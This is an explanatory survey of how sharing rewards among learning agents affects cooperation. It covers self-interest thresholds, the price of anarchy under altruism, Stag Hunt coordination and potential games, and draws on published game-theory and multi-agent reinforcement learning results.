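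Salahshour and Couzin also ran evolutionary simulations in which agents inherited the weight they put on a partner's payoff and could recognise other agents' weights. Mutants that put weight on their partners' payoffs readily invaded selfish populations. With a temptation payoff of 5, cooperation spread once the reward for mutual cooperation rose above 4. If the other two payoffs are 1 and 0, the Stag Hunt range also first appears above 4, along with agents that cooperate only with partners altruistic enough to cooperate back.

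### Public goods and larger groups

In the linear public goods game, each of $n$ agents has a dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by $k$ and pays it out equally to all $n$ agents, whether they contributed or not. If $k$ lies between 1 and $n$, a contributed dollar earns the group more than a dollar but returns less than a dollar to the contributor. After equal exchange, contributing a dollar changes the agent's reward by

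$$s\left(\frac{k}{n}-1\right) + (1-s)\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k}{n} - s$$

so contributing pays when the own share is below $k/n$. Suppose four agents have a fund that doubles the money. A contributed dollar returns 50 cents to each of them, so the contributor loses 50 cents and each of the others gains 50. At an own share of 0.6 the contributor ends up 10 cents worse off, and at 0.4 it ends up 10 cents better off. The threshold is 0.5.

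The threshold does not depend on the other agents' contributions, because they do not appear in the formula. There is therefore no middle range like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and all agents start cooperating at the same threshold. Cooperation can also increase in steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, consider a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by one factor and the rest by a lower one. With four agents and factors of 3 and 1.6, agents contribute the first part when their own share is below 0.75, but they contribute everything only when it is below 0.4.

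The threshold $k/n$ falls as the group grows, mostly because each agent's reward is divided among more agents. With a hundred agents and a doubling fund, each can keep only 2% of its own reward. The remaining 98% is spread over 99 others, so an agent still values its own dollar about twice as much as any other agent's. With four agents and the same fund, the ratio is three to one.

Group size affects the threshold only if each agent's benefit from another's cooperation shrinks as the group grows. Suppose an agent that cooperates loses 1 unit of reward and every other agent gains 3, as a street lamp lights the road for any number of neighbours. The threshold is then 0.75 for any group size. If the other agents instead split a total benefit of 3, the threshold is $3/(n+2)$, which is 0.75 for two agents and 0.25 for ten.

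### Stable cooperation and guaranteed cooperation

An earlier measure asks for less. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple $\alpha$ of the group's total to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ that makes some outcome with the highest possible total a Nash equilibrium. Adding the total gives an agent's own payoff a weight of $1+\alpha$ and every other payoff a weight of $\alpha$, so in terms of the own share,

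$$s = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+n\alpha}$$

For the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfishness level is 2, which converts to an own share of 0.6. For four agents with a fund that doubles contributions, it is 0.5, which converts to an own share of 0.5. The two measures agree in both games.

The two measures differ when cooperation is risky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, Apt and Schäfer's criterion allows an own share of 0.8, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at that value. Willis and colleagues' criterion allows only 0.6, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium between the two values. Every Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero, although its players may well end up hunting hares, whereas the version that Willis and colleagues analyse has an $s^*$ of 2/3. A designer can use the older measure to find when cooperation will last once agents have reached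 it. The newer measure is safer for agents that start out selfish, because it identifies when rational agents will cooperate even if they expect the others not to.

Apt and Schäfer find that some games, including the tragedy of the commons, have an infinite selfishness level. Suppose two players each take an amount from a common resource, and each unit is worth 1 minus the total taken. Their combined payoff is highest when each takes 0.25. A player who then takes 0.01 more gains 0.0024 and lowers the combined payoff by only 0.0001. The ratio of private gain to group loss is even larger for a smaller excess, so no finite $\alpha$ removes the incentive to take slightly too much. But the excess may hardly matter. Selfish players reach 89% of the best combined payoff, and players with an own share of 0.6 reach 99%. Requiring the exact optimum can therefore mean requiring full sharing when much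 less would bring nearly all of the benefit.

### Sharing with the right agents

Equal exchange wastes some of the shared reward when agents affect one another unequally. Willis and colleagues (2023) imagine three players in a ring, where each can either take 1 for itself or give it up so that the next player receives 3. Under equal exchange the threshold is 0.6, because half of what each player gives away goes to someone whose actions don't affect it. If each player instead gives only to the one who can help it, each can keep 0.75 of its reward. With ten players in the ring, the threshold falls to 0.25 under equal exchange but stays at 0.75 under targeted giving.

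They call this second number the general self-interest level. In any division of rewards that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone, some agent keeps the smallest share of its own reward, and the general level is the largest that this smallest share can be. Targeting does not help when everyone affects everyone else equally or when one central player deals with all the others, because the general level then equals $s^*$. In the second case, the central player has to divide what it gives among all the others, and each needs enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

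Players may also differ in how much they can earn. Willis and colleagues multiply one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by three, so that mutual cooperation gives the players 9 and 3. The richer player is tempted to defect if it keeps more than half of its reward, but the poorer player needs only an eighteenth of that reward to be willing to cooperate. That leaves 4 units, and the minimum transfer needed for cooperation doesn't determine who should get them. If the poorer player gets them all, both end up with 6, and the richer player could object that its work was worth more. Willis and colleagues suggest giving any surplus to a third party, which divides it by a rule agreed beforehand and only among those who cooperated.

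The problem is harder if the group does best when only some of the agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues count such games as social dilemmas, but the definition Willis and colleagues use excludes them. In a three-player example where exactly two should cooperate, all three possible pairs of cooperators are stable if each player keeps 0.6 of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. Equal exchange cannot favour one pair over another, because it treats the players alike. If the players agree on roles in advance, targeted transfers can make the agreed role each player's best choice, but then each player keeps at most 3/11 of its own reward.

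Willis and colleagues find the general level by solving a set of linear inequalities, one for each player and each combination of the others' choices. With 17 players, this took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each additional player roughly tripled the time. A Markov game has far too many policies to write out an inequality for every combination, so researchers have to find its level through experiments.

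### Estimating the level with learning agents

Willis and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three Melting Pot games at a range of own shares and looked for the largest share that still gave good results for the group. Cooperation in these games is a matter of degree, so they compared the agents' total rewards instead of classifying each policy. Agents counted as fully cooperative if together they earned as much as the best-performing agents at any own share.

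Each agent learned independently with its own network, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. The agents first learned selfishly while the researchers added players one at a time, from one to the full group. The researchers then kept the full group and lowered the own share step by step until it amounted to a team reward. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 moves, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

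The second stage deliberately starts from selfish policies. If even these agents learn to cooperate when each keeps a given share of its own reward, cooperation is probably the only outcome learning can settle on at that share. This is the closest practical equivalent to requiring that cooperation be each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

To allow for chance, the researchers used Dunnett's test to compare the other own shares with the one that had the highest average total reward. They estimated $s^*$ as the largest own share whose total was not significantly worse than the best, with a cut-off of $p = 0.1$. The table gives the average total reward over the five runs for own shares near the threshold, with the standard deviation in brackets.

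| Own share | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | – | – | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

With seven agents, the estimated level is an own share of 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up. A team reward would mean an own share of 0.14. At the lower end of these ranges, an agent values its own apple 2.5 times as much as any other agent's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up.

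The difference between the two games is not robust to the choice of significance cut-off. In Clean Up, an own share of 0.29 failed the test at $p = 0.06$. It would have passed with the more usual cut-off of 0.05, and both games would then have had the same estimate.

In Commons Harvest, the dilemma develops as the group grows. In the selfish first stage, groups of two to four players kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and their total reward collapsed. Sharing rewards partly reversed this, but even the best seven-agent groups earned less in total than a single agent alone on the map. With a team reward, all seven would have done better if one had harvested as it had learned to alone while the other six waited in an empty corner. Their interests were fully aligned under that reward, so the remaining shortfall was a failure to coordinate.

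In a recording of Clean Up before sharing, three players cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped apples from growing. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and received only its share of the other players' rewards. This need not leave the cleaner much worse off than the others. At an own share of 0.25, if six agents collected 4,613 apples and the seventh none, the seventh would receive about 577 and the others about 673 each.

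As a check, the researchers trained new groups from the single-agent policies, without the two stages. Agents that kept all of their own reward again failed to cooperate. Agents with a team reward succeeded, and agents trained at $s^*$ did best in both games, perhaps because a larger own share makes it easier to learn which actions lead to reward. Agents with an own share slightly above $s^*$ also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. So $s^*$ is a cautious value for agents that have not already learned to defect. The range just above $s^*$ resembles the Stag Hunt range in the matrix games, where cooperation is stable but agents that are already defecting may not learn to cooperate.

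The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Its five players can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among everyone. Blue mushrooms give 3 to the other four players, and orange ones destroy red mushrooms. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, even though eating a red mushroom for 1 looks like defecting when a green one gives the eater only 0.4. The researchers then mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion, much as Hughes and colleagues had done, and played 225 episodes of each mixture. Commons Harvest and Clean Up qualified as social dilemmas. In the mushroom game, the total was highest with one defector, and players generally did better for themselves by cooperating.

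Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms is rewarded later, when the others eat the new ones. Agents that began training in the full group did not learn to seek this delayed reward and ate red. Agents that began alone, when a green mushroom gave them the full reward of 2, learned to eat green and kept doing so as players joined. The poor result came from a failure to learn, which changing whose reward counts did not fix.

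The same possibility complicates the other two estimates, because the measured $s^*$ depends on the policies PPO finds as well as on the game's incentives. Agents trained with another algorithm might cooperate at a higher own share or need a lower one. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds could change the estimates, and with five runs the standard deviations are large. They also gave every agent the same own share and divided the rest equally, so there are no comparable estimates yet for targeted sharing in Markov games.

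### When more altruism makes the worst outcome worse

In the social dilemmas above, once agents share enough for cooperation to be the best choice, it remains the best choice as they share more, up to a team reward. Other games don't have this property. Computer scientists measure how bad the results of self-interest can be with the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 2 means that self-interested players can end up with twice the total cost necessary. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

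Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who each minimise $(1-\alpha)$ times their own cost plus $\alpha$ times the total cost. At $\alpha = 0$ they are selfish, and at $\alpha = 1$ they have a team reward. In linear congestion games, players choose routes, and the delay on each road rises in proportion to the number of users, on top of any fixed delay. An earlier result, from Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, puts the price of anarchy in these games at

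$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}$$

which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. Chen and colleagues found a much steeper rise in cost-sharing games, where everyone who uses a facility splits its cost equally. There the price of anarchy is $n/(1-\alpha)$, which grows without limit. The table sets these values beside the upper limits on the price of stability, $2/(1+\alpha)$ for congestion and $(1-\alpha)H_n+\alpha$ for cost sharing, where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$.

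| Altruism $\alpha$ | Congestion, worst equilibrium | Congestion, best equilibrium (at most) | Cost sharing with 10 players, worst | Cost sharing with 10 players, best (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.33 | 20 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 2.97 | 1.05 | 100 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | No limit | 1.00 |

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen even though every player cares more about the others. Ten players can use either of two facilities, one costing 1 in total and the other 20. All ten start at the expensive one and pay 2 each. If one player moves to the cheap facility, it pays 1 and saves 1, but the remaining nine must still cover the 20, so together they pay 2 more. A selfish player moves anyway, and the others follow until everyone is at the cheap facility. A player with $\alpha = 0.5$ counts the others' extra 2 at half weight,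 which exactly cancels its own saving, so it stays. All ten can therefore remain at the expensive facility, paying 20 in total when they could pay 1.

The players are stuck because the move helps the group only if enough of them make it. A player who moves alone leaves the group worse off, so a player who cares about the others has reason not to go first. Players cannot get stuck this way in a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, because each act of cooperation raises the group's total reward whatever the others do. A designer should therefore check whether a useful change of behaviour still helps when only one agent tries it. If it doesn't, more sharing can keep the agents in a bad arrangement, even though it also makes the best arrangement more stable.

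These worst-case results don't hold for every kind of game, and agents may never end up in the worst case. If all players are equally altruistic and each picks one road from the same set, the bound on the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism rises. In a class of games where players build facilities that serve overlapping needs, the bound stays at 2 for any level of altruism.

Mixing altruistic and selfish players can also do harm. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) models traffic as a very large number of small users, such as considerate self-driving cars among selfish human commuters. Brown finds that in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, altruistic cars can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and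 it disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or 100%. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) look for conditions that guarantee altruistic drivers will reduce congestion on such networks.

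## How sharing changes which outcome agents learn

The price of anarchy measures a game's worst equilibrium, but not how likely agents are to reach it. When a game has several equilibria, sharing rewards can change which one the agents learn without eliminating any of them. The Stag Hunt is the simplest example, because the hunters fail only when each doubts that the other will turn up.

### How sure a hunter has to be

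Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, worked out how sharing affects this doubt. In their version, the safe option is foraging, and an agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | $h$ | $g$ |
| Forage | $c$ | $m$ |

The game is a Stag Hunt if $h > c \ge m > g$. Suppose an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability $p$. Hunting is at least as good as foraging if $ph + (1-p)g \ge pc + (1-p)m$, which means that $p$ must reach the threshold

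$$p^* = \frac{m-g}{h+m-g-c}$$

If a joint hunt gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging always gives 1 and hunting alone gives −2, then $p^*$ is 0.75. A selfish agent hunts only if it is at least 75% sure its partner will hunt too.

When the two agents play repeatedly, each chooses the best reply to its current belief about whether its partner will hunt. It becomes more confident that the partner will hunt after seeing it hunt, and less confident after seeing it forage. If both agents start above the threshold, they keep hunting because each sees the other hunt, and if both start below it, they keep foraging for the same reason. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how quickly each changes its belief. The starting beliefs that lead to an equilibrium are called its basin of attraction.

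Suppose an agent gives weight $1-\alpha$ to its own reward and $\alpha$ to its partner's. Its threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g)-\alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

When the agent weights its own and its partner's rewards equally, the probability of the partner hunting above which the agent does better by hunting falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Hunting alone is now worth −0.5 to the agent instead of −2, because its partner still gets 1 from foraging. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, instead of 1, because the partner gets −2. Both changes make hunting more attractive relative to foraging.

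If each agent's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the thresholds give these chances:

| Pair | Both start above their thresholds | One above, one below | Both below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One selfish, one with equal weights | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Both with equal weights | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Game theorists call the equilibrium with the larger basin risk-dominant. In this example, equal weights make hunting, rather than foraging, risk-dominant, although both remain equilibria.

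### What one prosocial agent can do

Peysakhovich and Lerer were mainly interested in a designer who controls only one of the agents. They proved that the basin of joint hunting grows with either agent's $\alpha$. They also proved that if either agent's $\alpha$ is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome the pair can settle on. The required value is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{m-g}{c-g}$$

At this weight, hunting is at least as good for the agent as the alternative whatever its partner does, so it hunts. Once it does, even an entirely selfish partner does best to hunt too, because $h$ is larger than $c$. The proof relies on the two agents ranking the equilibria in the same order, so that moving one agent toward the better equilibrium also moves the other. The result extends to games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt.

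The amount of prosociality needed depends on whether hunting alone benefits the partner. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for $h$, $c$, $m$ and $g$, a forager gains 2 if its partner hunts instead of foraging, and $\alpha^*$ is only one-third. In the earlier example, a forager gets 1 either way, so hunting alone helps nobody. There $\alpha^*$ is 1, and the theorem guarantees success only if the agent gives its own reward no weight. Equal weights improve the odds there but don't guarantee success.

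An agent that weights its partner's reward above its own can lower the pair's total reward in other games. At $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent would give up 5 units of reward to give its partner 1, leaving the pair 4 units worse off. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or below, an agent sacrifices its own reward only when the pair gains overall, which is why Peysakhovich and Lerer used only 0 and 0.5 in their experiments. Even 0.5 can be a mistake if the designer cares about only one agent's reward. A selfish partner can exploit that agent in a social dilemma, and the agent will hunt alone if its partner never learns to hunt.

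### Five hunters on a network

In the experiments, the agents learned by policy gradient from random starting policies. For the two-player matrix game, Peysakhovich and Lerer kept the payoffs of 2 and 1 and varied the loss from hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly as this loss increased. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee a good outcome.

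They then placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial could greatly increase the chance that the whole group hunted. When all five agents were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

The threshold helps explain the difference. If hunting alone gives a payoff of −2 and agents receive the average payoff from their games, a selfish agent with four neighbours should hunt only if at least three of them do. In the fully connected group, one committed hunter is only one of each other agent's four neighbours, which is below the threshold. In the star, the central agent is each outer agent's only neighbour, so once it hunts, the outer agents should hunt too.

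A group can also fail to coordinate when every member is prosocial. In the weak-link game, five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but all choosing the same effort is an equilibrium at any level. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high.

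Suppose the multiple is 2 and an agent's four partners choose their efforts at random. The lowest of several random efforts is usually small, so a selfish agent does best to choose 0. An agent with a team reward does best to choose 2, because it counts the benefit to the others. But if all five then choose 2, none has a reason to go higher, because an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff without raising anyone else's. Sharing has raised each agent's payoff from 0 to 2, when 5 was possible. The players stuck at the expensive facility in the previous section had the same problem.

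### Hunting on a grid

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested four games in which agents had to learn whole policies from screen pixels. In their grid version of the Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 point. A stag follows whichever agent is closer, and it gives both agents 5 points if they reach it together but injures an agent that meets it alone. In their Harvest game (which is different from Commons Harvest), a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both.

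Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the grid Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random often pick a mature plant by accident, and if one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Stag Hunt, the stag usually reaches one agent before the other arrives, so that agent learns to keep away, even if it is prosocial. When both are prosocial, the second agent also has a reason to come and save the first from injury. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they almost never reached it together by chance.

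In the other two games, Escalation and a version of Pong, a pair earns a reward for each further step of cooperation, but the penalty for being abandoned also grows with each step. The agents could cooperate for more or fewer steps, and their payoffs changed smoothly with both risk and prosociality. In the grid Stag Hunt and Harvest, by contrast, pairs tended to cooperate either always or never.

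These results support the theory's general prediction but also show its limits. The threshold $p^*$ is calculated for an agent that already knows what hunting together is worth. An agent that has to discover this may never collect the experience it needs, whatever weight it gives to its partner's reward.

### An early experiment with Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent agents to play Pong against each other in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one of the first studies of how deep reinforcement learning responds to a gradual change from opposed to shared interests. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. An agent always received −1 for losing a point. The reward for scoring, $\rho$, ranged from +1, as in the ordinary game, to −1, which penalized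 both agents whenever the ball went out.

Lowering $\rho$ reduces the competition and adds a loss that both players want to avoid. Exchanging rewards would not have worked here because the players' rewards in ordinary Pong sum to zero. If each player kept half of its own reward and gave the other half away, both would always receive nothing. For different values of $\rho$, the table gives the average number of times the paddles hit the ball before a point ended, with the standard deviation in brackets.

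| Reward for scoring, $\rho$ | Common part | Competitive part | Hits per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±1 | 7.15 (1.01) |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | ±0.75 | 6.93 (0.49) |
| 0 | −0.5 | ±0.5 | 4.31 (0.25) |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | ±0.25 | 6.20 (0.20) |
| −0.75 | −0.875 | ±0.125 | 409.50 (535.24) |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 654.66 (542.67) |

The agents' behaviour changed abruptly even though the incentives changed gradually. Rallies became shorter at first, then about 66 times longer between the −0.5 and −0.75 settings. At the cooperative end of the range, both agents sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, apparently without end. Staying at the edge was sensible because the agents occasionally made random moves, and a random move there could take them in only one direction.

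The standard deviations were very large because the agents found this arrangement in some rallies and missed it in others, even with identical rewards. They also stopped choosing to serve whenever $\rho$ was zero or negative. They could only lose points in a new rally, so they waited for a random action to start one.

### Searching through other reward functions

Randomizing a game's rewards, like changing the weight on a partner's reward, can make a good equilibrium easier to find. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many altered versions of a game's rewards and kept the policies that did best under the original rewards.

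They first showed that ordinary training rarely succeeds in a risky Stag Hunt. If both agents start with random policies, the probability that they learn to hunt together is at most $1-(p^*)^2$, the chance that at least one agent's initial probability of hunting is above the threshold $p^*$. With payoffs of 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging beside a hunter, 1 for foraging together and −10 for hunting alone, this limit is 16%. It falls to about 2% if the payoff for hunting alone is −100.

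Randomizing the rewards makes joint hunting a much more likely outcome, because in many of the altered games, training reaches it from a wide range of starting policies. Tang and colleagues proved that if the four payoffs are drawn at random from −1 to 1, at least one of $N$ training runs reaches joint hunting with probability at least $1-0.6^N$, which exceeds 99% for ten runs. In practice, Tang and colleagues then continue training the best policies on the original rewards, which corrects any behaviour that made sense only in the altered game.

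They tested the method in a grid game much like Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt, where it found better policies than six alternatives, including agents trained on the sum of both rewards. They also used Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can trap prey together, but the larger one may eat its partner. In the more aggressive version, a player earns reward for any part of its partner it eats, and the partner loses none. The table shows one agent's average reward in this version, measured by the original rules over three training runs.

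| Reward during training | Reward earned | Joint hunts | Times one ate the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, best of several parallel runs | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Team reward, half the bonus for eating the partner | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Team reward, no bonus for eating the partner | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Own reward, no bonus for eating the partner | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Best altered reward, then the original rewards | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

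Sharing rewards helped, but removing the bonus for eating the partner helped more, even when each agent kept its whole reward. Once they had grown large enough, the best agents earned part of their reward by taking turns letting the other eat pieces of them, which gave the eater points and cost the eaten player none. This raised measured social welfare, although the players were mostly passing the same material back and forth.

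### Potential games

Theorists have looked for general conditions under which learning must converge, and identical rewards provide one. Suppose the agents change policies one at a time, and only when the change raises their own return. Because they share the same reward, each change raises everyone's return. If there are finitely many policies, these changes must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

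The argument needs only a common function that rises whenever any agent improves its own return. In a potential game, there is a function $\Phi$, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as the return of the agent that changed policy:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $V_i$ is the expected return of agent $i$, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ are its old and new policies, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies.

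The Stag Hunt has a potential even when its players are selfish. With the earlier payoffs, an agent loses 3 if it leaves a foraging pair to hunt alone and gains 1 if it joins a lone hunter. The first column of numbers below follows from these two payoff changes. With a team reward, the potential is the reward itself.

| Outcome | Potential, selfish agents | Potential, team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 1 | 2 |
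| One hunts, one forages | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both forage | 3 | 1 |

In each column, the potential has a peak where both agents hunt and another where both forage, since a change by either agent alone lowers it. Agents that only make changes that improve their own reward can therefore stop at either peak. But sharing moves the higher peak from foraging to hunting, and some learning rules favour the higher peak. One is logit response, in which agents revise their actions one at a time, usually choosing the best reply but occasionally trying something else. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) explain in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that as these trials become rare, the outcomes that persist in the long run are those with the highest potential. Selfish agents therefore end up foraging, while agents with a team reward end up hunting the stag together.

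In a Markov game, the potential has to be defined over complete policies. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent policy-gradient learners reach a Nash equilibrium in any Markov game with such a potential. They also found that a game can have a potential in every state but none overall, and that some Markov games with a potential contain states in which the agents' immediate rewards are completely opposed.

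### Rewards that are almost shared

Partial sharing usually leaves agents with some private interests, so an exact potential may not exist. An approximate potential may not be useful either, because small changes in payoffs can change how learning behaves. Candogan and colleagues give an example with two actions per player where lowering one payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below it makes learning cycle endlessly instead of converging steadily.

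Neither version of that game is close to having a potential, though, and they show that games that are close behave better. They measure the distance by comparing how much a player gains from each change of action in the game and in a potential game. If the largest difference is $\delta$ and the game has $H$ combinations of actions, then players who improve one at a time end up among outcomes where nobody can gain more than $\delta H$ by changing alone. For two players with two actions each, a distance of 0.01 means a possible gain of at most 0.04. For seven players with eight actions each, the same distance gives a limit of about 21,000, which is too large to be useful. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) also notes that this result requires players to take turns, and therefore studies a wider class of learning rules.

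*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to Markov games. Here $\alpha$ (not the prosociality weight above) is the largest mismatch, when one agent changes its policy, between the change in that agent's return and the change in the best available approximate potential. Policies that maximise this potential form an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its policy alone. Every finite Markov game has some value of $\alpha$, so the guarantee is useful only when $\alpha$ is small.

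One of their examples is a team game where each agent receives a common reward plus a private term no larger than $\kappa$. Equal exchange of rewards produces exactly this kind of game. The common reward is the group average, and the private term is the agent's distance from that average, shrunk by sharing. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, a private term of at most 0.1 per step gives a limit of 2,000. A simpler argument lowers this limit to 20. The discounted sum of the private terms always lies between $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ and $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so a change of policy can alter it by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

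Even the tighter limit guarantees little at the levels of sharing that worked in practice. One example is Clean Up with seven agents and an own share of 0.25, near the level Willis and colleagues estimated for that game. If each agent eats at most one apple per step, $\kappa$ is about 0.11 and the limit on $\alpha$ is about 21. Agents in those experiments each collected roughly a third of an apple per step, which gives a return of about 33 at the same discount factor. The theory therefore rules out only deviations that would gain an agent more than about two-thirds of its return.

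More training doesn't remove this uncertainty. Guo and colleagues measure the largest amount any agent could gain by changing its policy, averaged over training. Their upper bound on this gain has one term that shrinks with training and another, proportional to $\alpha$, that doesn't. They acknowledge that their bounds may be far too pessimistic, and agents in their experiments came much closer to equilibrium than the bounds guarantee. In one experiment, 16 players voted on a project that benefited everyone if at least half approved. Some players had private preferences almost as large as the common reward, yet the group learned to approve the project often enough to keep it going.

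The newest results require agents to know less. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers agents that observe the state and their own rewards but not one another's actions. Training shrinks only part of the limit, and a part that depends on $\alpha$ remains. Halving the part that shrinks takes about 16 times as much training if agents hold their policies fixed while collecting data, and about 180 times as much if they update at every step of a single continuous run.

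### Convergence to a poor equilibrium

None of these theorems guarantees a good outcome. Two hunters who both forage have converged on a poor outcome, and so has a weak-link group whose members all choose an effort of 2. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on learning in Markov games does not address which equilibrium agents reach or how much total reward it brings.

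More computing power may not help agents reach a better equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses independent learners that never stop exploring, and finds that they settle on the equilibrium least affected by a partner's mistakes. In its example, that equilibrium is worth 3 although another is worth 4, and neither more data nor a larger network closes the gap. Language-model agents can also settle on the lower-paying equilibrium. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90% of ordinary training runs on a repeated Stag Hunt ended with both agents hunting hare.

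Agents with identical rewards do not always learn the outcome that is best for them all. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) examines small games in which all agents agree on the best outcome. In most of these games, the first policy updates lead away from that outcome, because agents that still act at random rarely cooperate and failed attempts lower their rewards. Ordinary updates favoured the best outcome only after the researchers raised its reward.

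Changing the learning rule can also change which outcome agents learn. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, gave agents an update that accounts for how their behaviour affects what their partners learn. On a grid of 441 starting points in a Stag Hunt, this raised the share that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%, with the game's rewards unchanged. The results with neural networks were much noisier. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes a rule that favours the equilibrium where the worst-off player earns most. In a Stag Hunt, agents using this rule hunt the stag together most of the time.

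A designer may still have reason to prefer the safer equilibrium. In a spatial Stag Hunt from *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), hunting stag together gave a reward of 4 and hunting hare gave 2. Agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag, and more risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare. When the researchers made a partner's behaviour less reliable, the stag hunters lost much of their reward, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

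## Working out which agent earned a shared reward

Agents in a Stag Hunt can miss the better outcome because neither can rely on the other to hunt the stag. Sharing rewards can also slow learning, because the more of an agent's reward comes from others, the harder it is for the agent to tell what its own actions achieved.

### Signal and noise

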